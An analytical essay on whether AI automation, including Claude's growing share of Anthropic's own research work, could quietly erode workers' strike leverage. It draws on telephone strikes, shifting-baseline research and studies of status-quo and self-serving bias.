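If people alone did some kind of bottleneck work, the amount done would stay fixed while machines did more and more of everything else. That imbalance would slow growth, so eventually it would become worthwhile to use compute for this work too. In the long run, machines therefore do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work.

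People can keep doing this work alongside the machines, and each person frees the compute that would otherwise do the job. Suppose a job takes 100 units of compute, and each unit could produce 30 cents' worth of goods an hour elsewhere. An employer would then pay a person up to $30 an hour, and competition between employers would push the wage up to that level. Wages stay above zero because compute is scarce. Accessory work that only people still do pays less than automating it would cost, or somebody would automate it.

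Suppose a million people earn $30 an hour in an economy where machines can do everything. Together they produce as much as 100 million units of compute. If the data centres have 100 million units, a walkout by all the workers would halve output. If the data centres have 9.9 billion units, the same walkout would reduce output by 1 percent, even though the wage is still $30 an hour.

Even the walkout that halved output wouldn't hurt employers, because they would lose $30 million of output an hour but save the same amount in wages. In today's economy, a walkout by everyone would cost employers far more than it saved in wages, because the machines, buildings and land would stand idle too. Competitive pay reflects what one more worker adds, but a general strike removes all the workers at once. Two economies can therefore pay the same wages even if a strike would do far more damage in one than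 in the other.

Whether pay would give any warning depends on what holds automation back. Restrepo finds that if compute is the constraint, firms automate a group's last task only once the group's wage equals the cost of the compute, so the wage doesn't drop at that point. If firms instead don't yet know how to automate the work, the group earns a premium because only its members can do it, and loses that premium suddenly when someone discovers how to automate its last task. In that case the pay cut comes at the same time as the loss of leverage, too late to serve as a warning.

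Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI, because some people could always produce things in the old way, and if they would earn more that way, the economy wasn't using them efficiently. Labour's share of national income would still fall towards zero. He writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed."

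Pay could even rise as workers become replaceable. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models the loss of meaning people may feel when a machine could do their job. In the model, if wages adjust fully, employers have to pay more to make up for that loss.

Economists disagree about several of Restrepo's assumptions:

- **Machines can do everything at some price.** Many people would say that a therapist or a nurse has to be human. Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for any missing human touch. The law could also reserve some jobs for people. *GATE* (2025), another economic model of AI automation, mentions rules protecting lawyers and judges as a bottleneck that it doesn't yet include.
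- **The last bottlenecks will fall.** Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, derive conditions under which automation stays partial forever. Even where it becomes complete, they find that the final stretch is always slow. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) takes Gans and Goldfarb's paper as another reason to doubt that labour's share will collapse.
- **Compute is the only scarce thing besides people.** Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that a fixed supply of something like minerals could cause growth to stall and wages to collapse. Restrepo accepts that his argument about total wages breaks down if other scarce resources matter, but thinks the damage would be limited.

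Restrepo also assumes competitive markets, so nobody in his model bargains or goes on strike. He shows that people could earn decent pay without any leverage, but he doesn't show that they would lose leverage on any particular date. The objections about protected jobs and slow automation matter most here, because a strike can still stop production as long as people can withhold one task that everything else depends on, even if machines do all the other work.

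### American telephone strikes

In 1968, 200,000 members of the Communications Workers of America struck 20 companies in AT&T's Bell System, which then ran most of the country's telephones. Time's *Telephones* reported only minor breakdowns in the highly automated long-distance network. Late one night, the union's negotiator in New York dialled its president in Washington directly to tell him "We've got it here!", and the president used the same network to alert 19 other strike teams.

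In Dissent's *Work & Technology in Telephone*, an employee of New York Telephone recalls that 38,000 workers who maintained the network struck the company for over seven months in 1971 and 1972 and lost. The writer says that over the next decade they also lost skills, jobs and strength as unionists, partly because of new technology.

The August 1983 strike was much bigger, with 675,000 workers from three unions out for 22 days. Accounts of its effect on service differ. The Christian Science Monitor's *Automation turns job security into major union battle cry* reported that the public was pleasantly surprised by how well the system worked without the strikers. According to the American Postal Workers Union's *Labor History* (2025), service suffered so badly that AT&T had to listen. Managers were working more than 12 hours a shift, and Hurricane Alicia had damaged lines in Texas.

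Both accounts could be right, because they describe different parts of the service. Calls went through automatically, but workers still had to repair lines and install new ones. A single figure for s would hide this difference.

The unions won higher pay and better job security from AT&T. The contract also included $36 million for retraining and three years' protection from pay cuts for workers pushed into lower-level jobs by new technology. A union spokesman quoted by The Christian Science Monitor warned against drawing conclusions for other industries, since few unions were bargaining with the world's largest company. AT&T could afford to be generous, so its concessions don't reliably show how much the strike hurt it.

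More precise figures are available for 1986, when 155,000 CWA members struck against what remained of AT&T after the government broke up the Bell System. The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T appears to hold upper hand in labor dispute* reported that 90 percent of long-distance calls were automated. For the rest, AT&T sent in more than 10,000 managers to replace 36,000 operators.

If each manager handled as many calls as an operator, the managers would have covered about 28 percent of the operators' work, or 3 percent of all long-distance calls. With 12-hour shifts, they might have covered 4 percent. About 93 or 94 percent of calls would then still have gone through, nearly all of them because of the machines. This estimate counts calls rather than revenue, and managers new to a switchboard were probably slower than the operators they replaced.

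A stock analyst told the paper that the strike wouldn't affect AT&T unless it lasted 30 days or more. Business customers already waited three months for new equipment, so AT&T would lose few sales if installation was delayed. In the formula, a day's lost output therefore doesn't always cost a day's margin. AT&T also had advantages besides automation. Employees of the separate local telephone companies were still at work because their contracts ran until August, and the second-largest union had already reached a tentative deal.

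Moody argues in *Worker Resistance in Telecommunications* that strikes had never been able to shut down automated phone service, even before electronic switching. They disrupted only repairs, installation and operator calls, which did little harm to a company with a near-monopoly. To have any effect, a strike had to last a long time and become a political movement, as the four-month strike at the regional phone company NYNEX did in 1989.

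By 1998, when Moody was writing, competition had given the workers back some of their leverage. Machines could still carry calls through a strike, but they couldn't install or repair digital services. That work had become more valuable because companies were competing for business customers who wanted it done immediately and could go elsewhere. A two-day strike by 73,000 workers at Bell Atlantic and a two-week strike at US West helped the union win limits on forced overtime and subcontracting.

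Competition between companies can help workers win a strike but make it harder for them to keep their jobs afterwards. It makes a stoppage more expensive for the company, because customers who leave during a strike may never come back. But it also makes it harder for the company to pass on a raise to its customers, which is why competition might seem to weaken workers under the Hicks–Marshall rules.

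Moody reports that the regional companies eliminated between 30 and 60 percent of their union jobs after the breakup, and that the unionised share of the industry's workforce fell from 55 percent in 1983 to about 27 percent in 1997. He blames the breakup, new competitors, mergers and cost-cutting. But calls had gone through without the strikers in 1968, before these losses, and the unions could still bring out 675,000 people in 1983. Anyone judging the unions' leverage by employment in 1983 would have missed how little a strike could disrupt ordinary calls.

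The record doesn't show how far leverage had fallen by then. Measuring the decline would require a comparable strike from before automatic dialling. Moody's account suggests that much of the loss came earlier.

### The staff of an AI company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

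By October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) was reporting, from Anthropic's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote 90 percent of its own code. Anthropic's leaders had already quoted 90 percent or more using a looser count that included scripts and experimental code, so the change since May may be smaller than it looks.

Coding is only part of AI research and development. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this research and development AI does. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. The share had been under 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*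 (2026). By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work ran entirely without people.

Neither the 26 percent nor the 90 percent figure measures how much output Anthropic would retain during a strike. It might keep more than a quarter of its research going if research tasks simply added up and managers could do the supervising, but almost none if every project had to wait for a person to check the code or choose the next experiment.

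Some evidence supports the bottleneck view. Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. But the company is automating parts of this work too. Claude now reviews proposed code changes, and Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

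Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for its best model in November 2025. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

The people who choose research directions are also often senior, and some might stay at work during a strike, as AT&T's managers did. Existing models could go on serving customers for a while without new research. But an AI company that stopped improving its models could quickly lose customers to its rivals, and losses of that kind made the telephone strikes of 1998 effective. The staff's leverage may therefore depend less on how much code Claude writes than on how long the company could keep its customers without improving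 its models.

Outsiders can check little of this. Claude models did the ratings behind the 26 percent figure. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's evaluators had unusual access, but their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. No stoppage has tested how much of the company's research would continue without its staff.

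## Why slow change escapes notice

A table can show a plant's retained output before and after automation side by side, but the people who work there experience the two levels years apart. By the time the plant is automated, some have forgotten the earlier level and others joined too late to have known it.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in a 1995 paper, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that fisheries scientists tended to judge a fish stock against its size at the start of their own careers. If it shrank while they worked, their successors took the smaller stock as normal. Suppose a stock loses a third of its fish during each career. It would fall from 100 to 67 in the first generation, to 44 in the second, and to 30 in the third. Each generation would say that a third of the fish had gone, although the stock had fallen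 by 70 percent overall.

A shifting baseline is this drift in the standard people use to judge change. Pauly later wrote more broadly in The Solutions Journal that every generation starts by assessing "the state of the world and society around it" and measures later changes against that. This version could also apply to unions, though Pauly's evidence came from fisheries.

In creeping normality, a related idea, people accept a large change because it comes in small steps, though they would have rejected it all at once. This can happen even when nobody forgets how things used to be. A union could remember every concession it has made since 1990 and still find each new one too small to strike over. Better records, which would help a union that had forgotten its old position, might not help this one.

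### Forgetting and never having known

Baselines can shift generationally, when newcomers never knew the earlier state, or personally, when people who were there forget it. Older colleagues can correct a newcomer, but if everyone has forgotten, only a written record can help.

Researchers also need a record to show that either form exists. If older people say there used to be more birds, they could be right or just nostalgic, and only past bird counts can show which. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) describes an early test in which Papworth and colleagues studied what villagers knew about birds and found that knowledge was disappearing between generations. The team warned that memories of past conditions can be "warped by time" and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

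*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species. It found the generational form of the syndrome, but Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that only a few participants showed the personal form, meaning they knew which birds were common today but didn't remember any change. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants had a more accurate sense of the decline and were also more likely to support conservation.

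Not every test has found the effect. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of environmental managers, found that experience had no significant effect on how abundant they thought six species were, had once been or should be. Its power analysis suggested that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. Perhaps professionals rely less on memory because they can look up population figures. A union official usually has no such figures for how much of a plant would keep running in a strike.

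### How quickly odd weather becomes ordinary

People can also adjust within a few years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measures how long Americans keep commenting on unusual temperatures. It uses 2.18 billion Twitter posts that 12.8 million users sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, the study counted the posts that mentioned weather and compared the temperature with that week's 1981–1990 average, controlling for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

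People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But if a county had unusually cold weather at the same time of year for more than about five years running, people stopped remarking on it. Interest in unusually hot, humid weather faded even faster, though that estimate was less precise. The pattern suggested that people judge today's weather against the weather of two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to the more recent of those years.

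People might have stopped commenting because they had found ways to cope. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Mood was worse in extreme temperatures, and it was still worse after five to ten years of them, even though people had long since stopped finding them surprising enough to mention.

A moving baseline of this kind hides the total size of a change. If the temperature rises steadily by r degrees a year, and people compare it with the weather of L years ago on average, then:

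change people notice = r × L

The formula doesn't include the number of years since the warming began. With warming of 0.05 degrees a year and a lag of four years, the weather always seems 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, even after fifty years, when it is 2.5 degrees warmer than when the warming began. Natural variation can easily hide a 0.2-degree difference. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of a high-emissions century, an average of 26 percent of years were cooler than people would have expected.

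The number of posts shows what people think is worth mentioning, which isn't quite what they remember or believe. Someone may know that winters used to be colder but be tired of saying so. The results also cover only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues think that storms, droughts, fires and floods may be harder to get used to.

They call their finding a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog will jump out of boiling water but sit still in water that heats slowly until it dies. They also call the metaphor apocryphal, and their Twitter evidence doesn't depend on the story being true. In fact, a frog dropped into boiling water would die, and frogs in gradually warming water normally become more active and try to get out. A few experimenters in the 1870s reported that frogs stayed put if the heating was slow enough, but modern biologists reject the story. In a 2018 experiment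 that used a dry container instead of water, all 15 normally hydrated bullfrogs left as it heated up.

### Trends and yes-or-no events

Slow change can escape notice even when people can see the whole record. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 799 people that compared two ways of showing the same warming. In the first experiment, as described in SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, participants read about a fictional town where people skated on the lake each winter. Some then saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, while the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers write in Springer Nature Communities' *Informing the Boiling Frog* that they generated the data so that the two trends were equally strong.

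People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. With data from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Liu and colleagues put the overall effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. The difference is clear, but many people who saw the temperature graph still noticed the warming.

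In follow-up experiments with 398 people, Liu and colleagues found signs that yes-or-no data create an "illusion" of sudden shifts. Seventy-three percent of those who saw the lake data thought the pattern changed at a particular point, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. Losing a skating tradition may also upset people more than a line on a graph does, and the researchers accept that emotion could play a part.

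Just telling people that a change will be abrupt may not have the same effect. *Tipping points ahead* divided 381 participants into four groups. Three read descriptions of climate change as linear, nonlinear or neither, and the fourth read nothing. Average concern was between 5.62 and 5.67 on a seven-point scale in all four groups. Participants were already worried, which left limited room for concern to rise, but the result is a reason not to expect much from dramatic wording alone.

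A strike can give a yes-or-no result, as the lake does, because it either stops the plant or doesn't. But the lake freezes or doesn't every winter without anyone deciding to test it, while a union may go twenty years between strikes. After a failed strike, members might also date the union's loss of leverage to that week, even though the output the plant could retain during a strike had been rising slowly for a decade.

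### What union members have to remember

Union members who joined after the last big strike have no memory of what a strike could do. If a tenth of a workforce leaves each year at random, 35 percent of those who took part in a strike will still be there after ten years, and 12 percent after twenty. In practice, new recruits tend to leave sooner than long-serving workers, so more of the strikers would probably remain, but a generation can still pass much faster in a workplace than in a family.

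There doesn't seem to be a good figure for how many American union members have ever been on strike. The closest is from YouGov's *Labor Unions* (2024), a poll of 1,130 American adults. Seven percent of them had been on strike at some point, as had 14 percent of those in households with a union member. Only about 45 percent of the respondents in union households were members themselves, so even if all the strikers in those households were members, at most about 31 percent of the members had ever been on strike. This ceiling is rough because the poll included only 161 people in union households.

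Data from the World Values Survey (2021) are consistent with the figure for all adults. In its 2011 American survey, 185 of 2,232 people gave a valid answer to a follow-up question about recently joining strikes. If interviewers asked that question only of people who had ever joined a strike, about 8 percent of those surveyed had joined one.

Whole unions can lack recent experience too. Leeds University Business School's *Strike statistics in Britain* (2025) reports that 64 percent of British unions neither held a ballot on industrial action nor took any from 2018 to 2023. Most members belong to other, larger unions, so this figure is a better guide to how many unions lack experience than to how many workers do.

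Frangi, Boodoo and Hebdon (2020), in *Demobilised or dormant*, argue that a strike is an "experience good", meaning that people can hardly judge its value until they have tried it. Workers who have never struck have to rely on the local reputation of strikes. That reputation isn't always bad. Of 9,332 employees in 24 countries who had never struck, 44 percent said they might join a strike. The share ranged from 9 percent in the Philippines to 77 percent in Sweden.

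Frangi and colleagues found no significant link between people's willingness to strike and the working days their country had lost to stoppages over the previous five years. One would expect a strong link if people's ideas about strikes faded as quickly as their surprise at the weather. Willingness was higher in countries that were richer, freer or had more workers covered by collective agreements. The study included only 24 countries, so it could have missed a modest effect of recent strikes, but it suggests that institutions can keep the idea of striking alive among people who have never done it.

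The YouGov poll fits poorly with a simple story of generational forgetting. Adults under 30 were less likely than those aged 65 and over to have ever been on strike (4 percent against 13 percent), but more likely to think strikes were an effective way for workers to get what they want (67 percent against 53 percent). Perhaps younger people had followed successful strikes in the news, or older people remembered defeats. Politics could also explain some of the gap.

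Underrating a loss is different from overrating what remains. A young fisher who has never seen a full sea may know exactly how few fish there are today. Someone who has only known a weak union may likewise judge its present strength correctly without knowing that it used to be stronger. The person most likely to overrate the union is a veteran of a great victory thirty years ago, whose baseline hasn't shifted. Newcomers who learn about strikes from that veteran could inherit the mistake.

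Shifting baselines help explain how people's leverage can fall without their noticing, but not why they would overestimate it. They could even make people's estimates more realistic. Overestimates must have another cause, such as old reputations that nobody has tested.

Contracts can hide a decline in bargaining power even from union members with good memories. Negotiators usually start from the existing contract, so they compare each offer with terms from about three years earlier. If retained output at a plant rises by two percentage points a year, it rises by only six points between contracts, which may not seem worth a fight, but by 60 points over thirty years. The union may never see even the six-point rise, because it sees only the company's offer.

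### Where the comparison with fish and weather breaks down

Fish stocks and temperatures can be measured even when people misremember them. Moore and colleagues used temperature records going back to 1981 to show that people's idea of normal had shifted. Fisheries scientists now use old catch records to estimate how large a stock was before their own data began. Latent leverage mostly leaves no such record, so workers who suspect their memories are wrong have little to check them against.

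Regularly published figures can make up for much of what people forget. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that the share of American workers in a union fell from 20.1 percent in 1983 to 9.9 percent in 2024. The average drop was a quarter of a percentage point a year, which hardly anyone would notice at the time. But because the figures exist, Pew could ask people about the decline as a whole, and 60 percent of adults said it had been bad for the country. Nobody could run the same poll about retained output, and union membership is only a partial substitute for it.

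The lack of measurements also limits research. The bird studies compared people's impressions with known trends. To do the same for unions, researchers would need to estimate how much damage a strike could have done in, say, 1985, 2005 and 2025, and compare that with what members believed. Without such a study, the claim that workers have shifting baselines about their own leverage is only a plausible analogy. Even among birdwatchers and environmental managers, the evidence for shifting baselines is mixed.

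People get used to heat by living in it, and fishers learn about the stock from every catch. Workers don't experience a fall in latent leverage this way, because until they strike, a day at work feels the same no matter how much output their employer could maintain during a strike. They can get used only to the side effects, such as stingier offers or managers who no longer seem worried by a strike ballot. If those don't appear, workers have nothing to adjust to and may go on believing what they believed before.

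### Whether AI is too fast for this

Pauly's mechanism requires a decline that lasts longer than a career. AI is changing some workplaces much faster than that. At Anthropic, it took about fifteen months for Claude to go from writing very little of the new code to writing most of it. Anyone who has worked there since 2024 has seen both states, so the generational form of the mechanism is unlikely to hide the change from anyone except recent hires.

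Fast change should also be harder to forget. In the formula, the change people notice grows with its speed. If retained output rose by 20 points a year instead of two, it would rise by 60 points within one three-year contract, and a union comparing that contract with the last would face the entire loss at once. The Twitter users in Moore and colleagues' study based their sense of normal weather on conditions from at least two years earlier. If people's expectations about their work adjust at a similar pace, a change that takes fifteen months would stand out. Nobody has shown that they do, and people may adjust differently to a tool they choose because it helps them than to weather, which they don't choose.

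Fast automation is easier to notice, but workers still have to work out what it does to their leverage. An engineer can remember writing all her own code and know that Claude now writes most of it, but she can't tell from that how much a walkout would hurt the company.

In other workplaces, AI may still spread slowly enough for the older mechanism to matter. A hospital or tax office might automate one procedure a year for twenty years, and new staff would learn whatever system was in place when they arrived. Change in any one office could remain gradual even while the technology advanced quickly.

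## Why people misjudge their own bargaining position

A worker can notice her office changing without asking how the change affects her bargaining power. If she expects to keep her job on much the same terms, she has no decision to make and little reason to ask. Status-quo bias, the tendency to stay with the present arrangement more than its merits justify, may be part of the explanation.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for this bias by giving 486 students, most of them in business school, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, a great-uncle had left them an inheritance, and they chose among four investments. Some students read that the inheritance was money, while others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Of the students who inherited money, 32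 percent chose municipal bonds, compared with 47 percent of those who inherited the bonds and 21 percent of those who inherited one of the other investments.

Some of these groups were small (only 19 students inherited the bonds), but most of the other questions produced the same pattern. Pooling them gave a simple rule:

share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it on equal terms

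An option that half of people would choose on equal terms is chosen by about 59 percent when it is the existing arrangement, and one that 10 percent would choose is chosen by about 25 percent. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two samples of just over 300 Americans each, found strong support for this effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions by Harvard employees, who could change health plans every year. Only about 3 percent did. Blue Cross/Blue Shield was the dominant plan in 1980 but lost ground to newer plans, mostly because new employees chose differently. The table shows the percentage of each group in the standard Blue Cross plan in 1986.

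| Age | Enrolled in 1985 or 1986 | Enrolled in 1979 or earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4 | 27.4 |
| 32–41 | 12.4 | 33.0 |
| 42–51 | 22.7 | 43.1 |
| 52–61 | 24.7 | 50.0 |

Some of the long-serving employees probably had good reasons to stay. Blue Cross let them choose their own doctors, and people who have seen the same doctor for years may not want to change. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan with the same freedom appeared in 1985, 466 people moved to it from the standard plan within a year, which suggests many were willing to switch plans if they could still choose their doctors.

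### When staying put is sensible

People may keep a familiar option because switching can take money and effort and an unfamiliar option carries more risk. Analysing the options also takes effort, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that it can be rational to study a decision carefully once and then stick with the result unless circumstances change significantly. People who have forgotten their reasons for a choice may still sensibly assume they had some. These explanations don't account for most of the questionnaire results, because switching was free and the students knew no more about the existing option than about the others.

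Status-quo bias affects what people choose, and students could show it in the inheritance question even if they understood the investments correctly. It affects perception only indirectly, through what people bother to find out. The experiments presented students with the alternatives, but in ordinary life, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser note, people may not even recognise that they have a decision to make.

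Suppose a union could pay an engineer $50,000 to estimate how much of a plant would keep running in a strike, and an early warning of lost leverage would be worth $2 million in better terms. The study is worth buying if the chance of such a loss is above 1 in 40. A union that thinks the chance is lower can reasonably skip the study. But if it bases its estimate on pay and staffing, it may go on thinking so while its leverage disappears. Waiting for circumstances to change before reassessing works badly when the union can't see the change that matters.

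Managers may favour the status quo too. In another question, students acted as a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. If managers treat the last contract the same way, they will move only part of the way towards the terms they could now impose. Workers' pay would then still seem to confirm that they had their old bargaining power.

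### What workers think they could earn elsewhere

A worker's outside option is the best alternative to her present job. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested whether people know what theirs is worth. In a representative German survey in 2019, they asked employees to imagine that they had to leave their job and had three months to find another in the same occupation. They then asked whether the new job would pay more, less or the same, and by how much.

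The researchers linked the answers to employment records and looked at what had happened to colleagues who left the same firm in the previous five years. They used only colleagues who had been unemployed before their next job, since these were less likely to have left by choice, and adjusted for firms where few people had left. Workers whose colleagues had gained 10 percent more by leaving expected to gain only about 1 percent more themselves, whereas they would have expected about 10 percent more if their beliefs were accurate.

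This estimate comes from just 206 workers, but it differs from what accurate beliefs would produce by far more than its margin of error. A second benchmark, which used machine learning to predict each person's pay after an involuntary move, gave almost the same result.

About 41 percent of employees expected exactly their current pay. Jäger and colleagues use the term "anchoring" for this tendency to stay close to the current wage. They also found it when they asked people where their pay ranked within their occupation. Fifty-one percent put themselves between the 40th and 60th percentiles, though only 20 percent belonged there.

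Anchoring leads some workers to underestimate what they could earn elsewhere and others to overestimate it. Suppose two people each earn €3,000 a month. One could earn 20 percent more elsewhere, and the other would have to accept 20 percent less. If both follow the German pattern, the first expects a gain of about 2 percent and the second a loss of about 2 percent, so each is wrong by about €540 a month.

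Workers at low-paying firms tended to underestimate their outside option. The error was about 10 percentage points at firms around the 24th percentile for pay, after adjusting for differences between their workers. Workers at high-paying firms had fairly accurate beliefs when judged against former colleagues' pay, but were too optimistic when judged against the machine-learning prediction.

The two benchmarks also give opposite results for the average worker, whose guess was about 6 points too low by the first and 5.5 points too high by the second. So the study is strong evidence that people underestimate how much their alternatives differ from their present job, and many of the lowest paid could have asked for more, but it doesn't show that German workers in general are overconfident.

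Anchoring can be rational, because a worker who knows little about pay elsewhere can use her own wage as a clue. People do respond to better information. Jäger and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2022 with 2,468 full-time employees and told about half of them what similar workers earned. Among those told, people who had guessed 10 points too low raised their estimate of their own outside option by about 5 points. The researchers estimated that a 10-point rise in that belief made people 2.6 percentage points more likely to say they would quit and 4 points more likely to say they would ask for a raise. The experiment measured these intentions but not what people later did.

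Unlike shifting baselines, anchoring could also explain why people would overrate their position during a decline. Suppose a bookkeeper earns €4,000 a month and could earn the same at other firms. Software then spreads through those firms, and the most she could earn elsewhere falls to €2,800, while her contract keeps her own pay at €4,000. If her beliefs follow the German pattern, she will think she could still get about €3,880 elsewhere. This is an extrapolation, because the study compared different workers at one time and didn't follow the same workers through a decline. If it holds, people would overrate their alternatives when pay elsewhere falls faster than their own, and underrate them when it rises faster.

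An outside option is only one part of leverage. A warehouse worker might wrongly believe both that nobody else would pay her more and that a strike would shut the warehouse.

### Self-serving judgments in negotiations

Beliefs about pay elsewhere also matter in collective bargaining, because negotiators use them to argue about what is fair. In Pennsylvania, teachers' unions and school boards often cite salaries in comparable districts. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* recounts how Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein wrote to the heads of both groups across the state to ask which districts each side considered comparable to its own.

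In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) compared the districts that teachers' unions and school boards each listed as comparable to their own. Teachers earned more in the districts the unions listed, and strikes were more common where the salaries on the two lists were further apart. Both sides negotiated real contracts, and Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov (2012), in *Playing against an Apparent Opponent*, cite the study as evidence that this kind of self-serving bias doesn't disappear with experience.

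In his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the economist David Autor sets out some limits of the teacher study. Negotiators may have listed convenient districts as a tactic, without believing they were the best comparison. Something else, such as a long feud between a union and its board, could have caused both the differing lists and the strikes.

An experiment that Autor also describes deals with the second problem. Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Each person privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and then the pair tried to settle. If they couldn't, they got the judge's actual award, and each side paid $25,000 in legal fees. (They played for real money at $1 for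 every $10,000.)

In an experiment described in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), some people learned which side of a legal case they were on before reading the testimony, and others learned afterwards. Everyone read the same testimony, so if learning their side first changed people's guesses about the case, it must have changed how they read the evidence. Those who learned their side first were less likely to settle, but the order no longer seemed to matter once the researchers accounted for differences in what people believed. The paper concludes that self-serving bias causes negotiations to fail and that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

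The judge's award, after fees, was each side's fallback. The actual award was $30,560, so by going to court the motorcyclist would have ended up with $5,560 and the driver would have paid $55,560. Any settlement between those amounts was better for both. But they didn't know the award, and could only compare an offer with their guesses. The motorcyclist would accept anything above his guess minus $25,000, and the driver would pay anything below hers plus $25,000. So at the outset there was room for a deal only if:

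motorcyclist's guess − driver's guess < $50,000

The same reasoning applies to strikes. Hicks attributed most strikes to differing estimates, but random errors would sometimes make both sides too cautious, making a settlement easier, while self-serving errors push the estimates apart. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, ran simulated negotiations in which failing to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased.

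This kind of bias is most likely when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about strike damage usually is. If an engineer guesses that a plant would struggle after two weeks of a strike, the union may expect collapse while managers expect a few late deliveries. Both could be overconfident, so there is no reason to assume that only the union is.

People can correct some of the bias. In a later version of the lawsuit experiment, people's guesses became much less biased after researchers warned them that litigants often overlook the flaws in their own case and asked them to write down the weaknesses in theirs. Landeo and colleagues describe this as one of the few methods that work, but add that it can be used only once a dispute has begun. By then, a union may already have asked for too much.

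### Other people's jobs and one's own

Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. But in another Pew survey published that year, only 32 percent of workers thought AI would reduce their own job opportunities in the long run.

Both answers could be right, so the 32-point gap doesn't necessarily show denial. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, everyone could correctly expect fewer jobs while nine in ten workers correctly expected to keep theirs. The gap may also partly reflect differences between the surveys, since the first included people who don't work and the questions covered different periods.

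A better test would be to ask a representative group of workers what share of today's jobs AI will eliminate and how likely it is to eliminate their own. Suppose 100 workers say, on average, that 30 percent of jobs will go but that their own job has a 10 percent chance of going. The first answer implies that about 30 of them will lose their jobs and the second implies about 10, so at least one answer must be wrong.

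Even then, the lower number might be the accurate one. People know the awkward parts of their own work, such as the customer who always phones or the form that never matches the database, and may wrongly assume that other people's jobs have none.

Neither number would measure leverage well. A worker could correctly tell a pollster that her job was safe and still be wrong to conclude that her employer feared a strike.

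### What this implies for collective leverage

If union members judge their bargaining strength by their pay, they are likely to overestimate it after losing leverage, for as long as the old contract protects them. The error would be largest just before the contract expires, when they have to decide what to demand. It should also be larger among well-paid workers, who have more to lose. Badly paid workers might underestimate their strength and never find out that they could have won more.

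Status-quo bias should make managers and unions slow to question the existing terms, which would keep the peace until one side revised its estimate of what a strike would do. If managers revised theirs first, they would offer less. The union would compare the offer with its last contract and with the best-paying workplaces elsewhere, and would probably see it as unfair. Loewenstein told Scientific American that people will often take a loss to avoid a payoff they consider unfair. Some members might therefore vote to strike even if they doubted they would win, so a strike vote isn't a reliable measure of how strong they think they are.

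None of these studies measured beliefs about collective leverage. The students chose investments, the German employees estimated their individual pay, and the Pennsylvania negotiators listed comparable districts. A group can also correct its members' mistakes if a union employs someone to study the equipment, or reinforce them if members hear only from each other.

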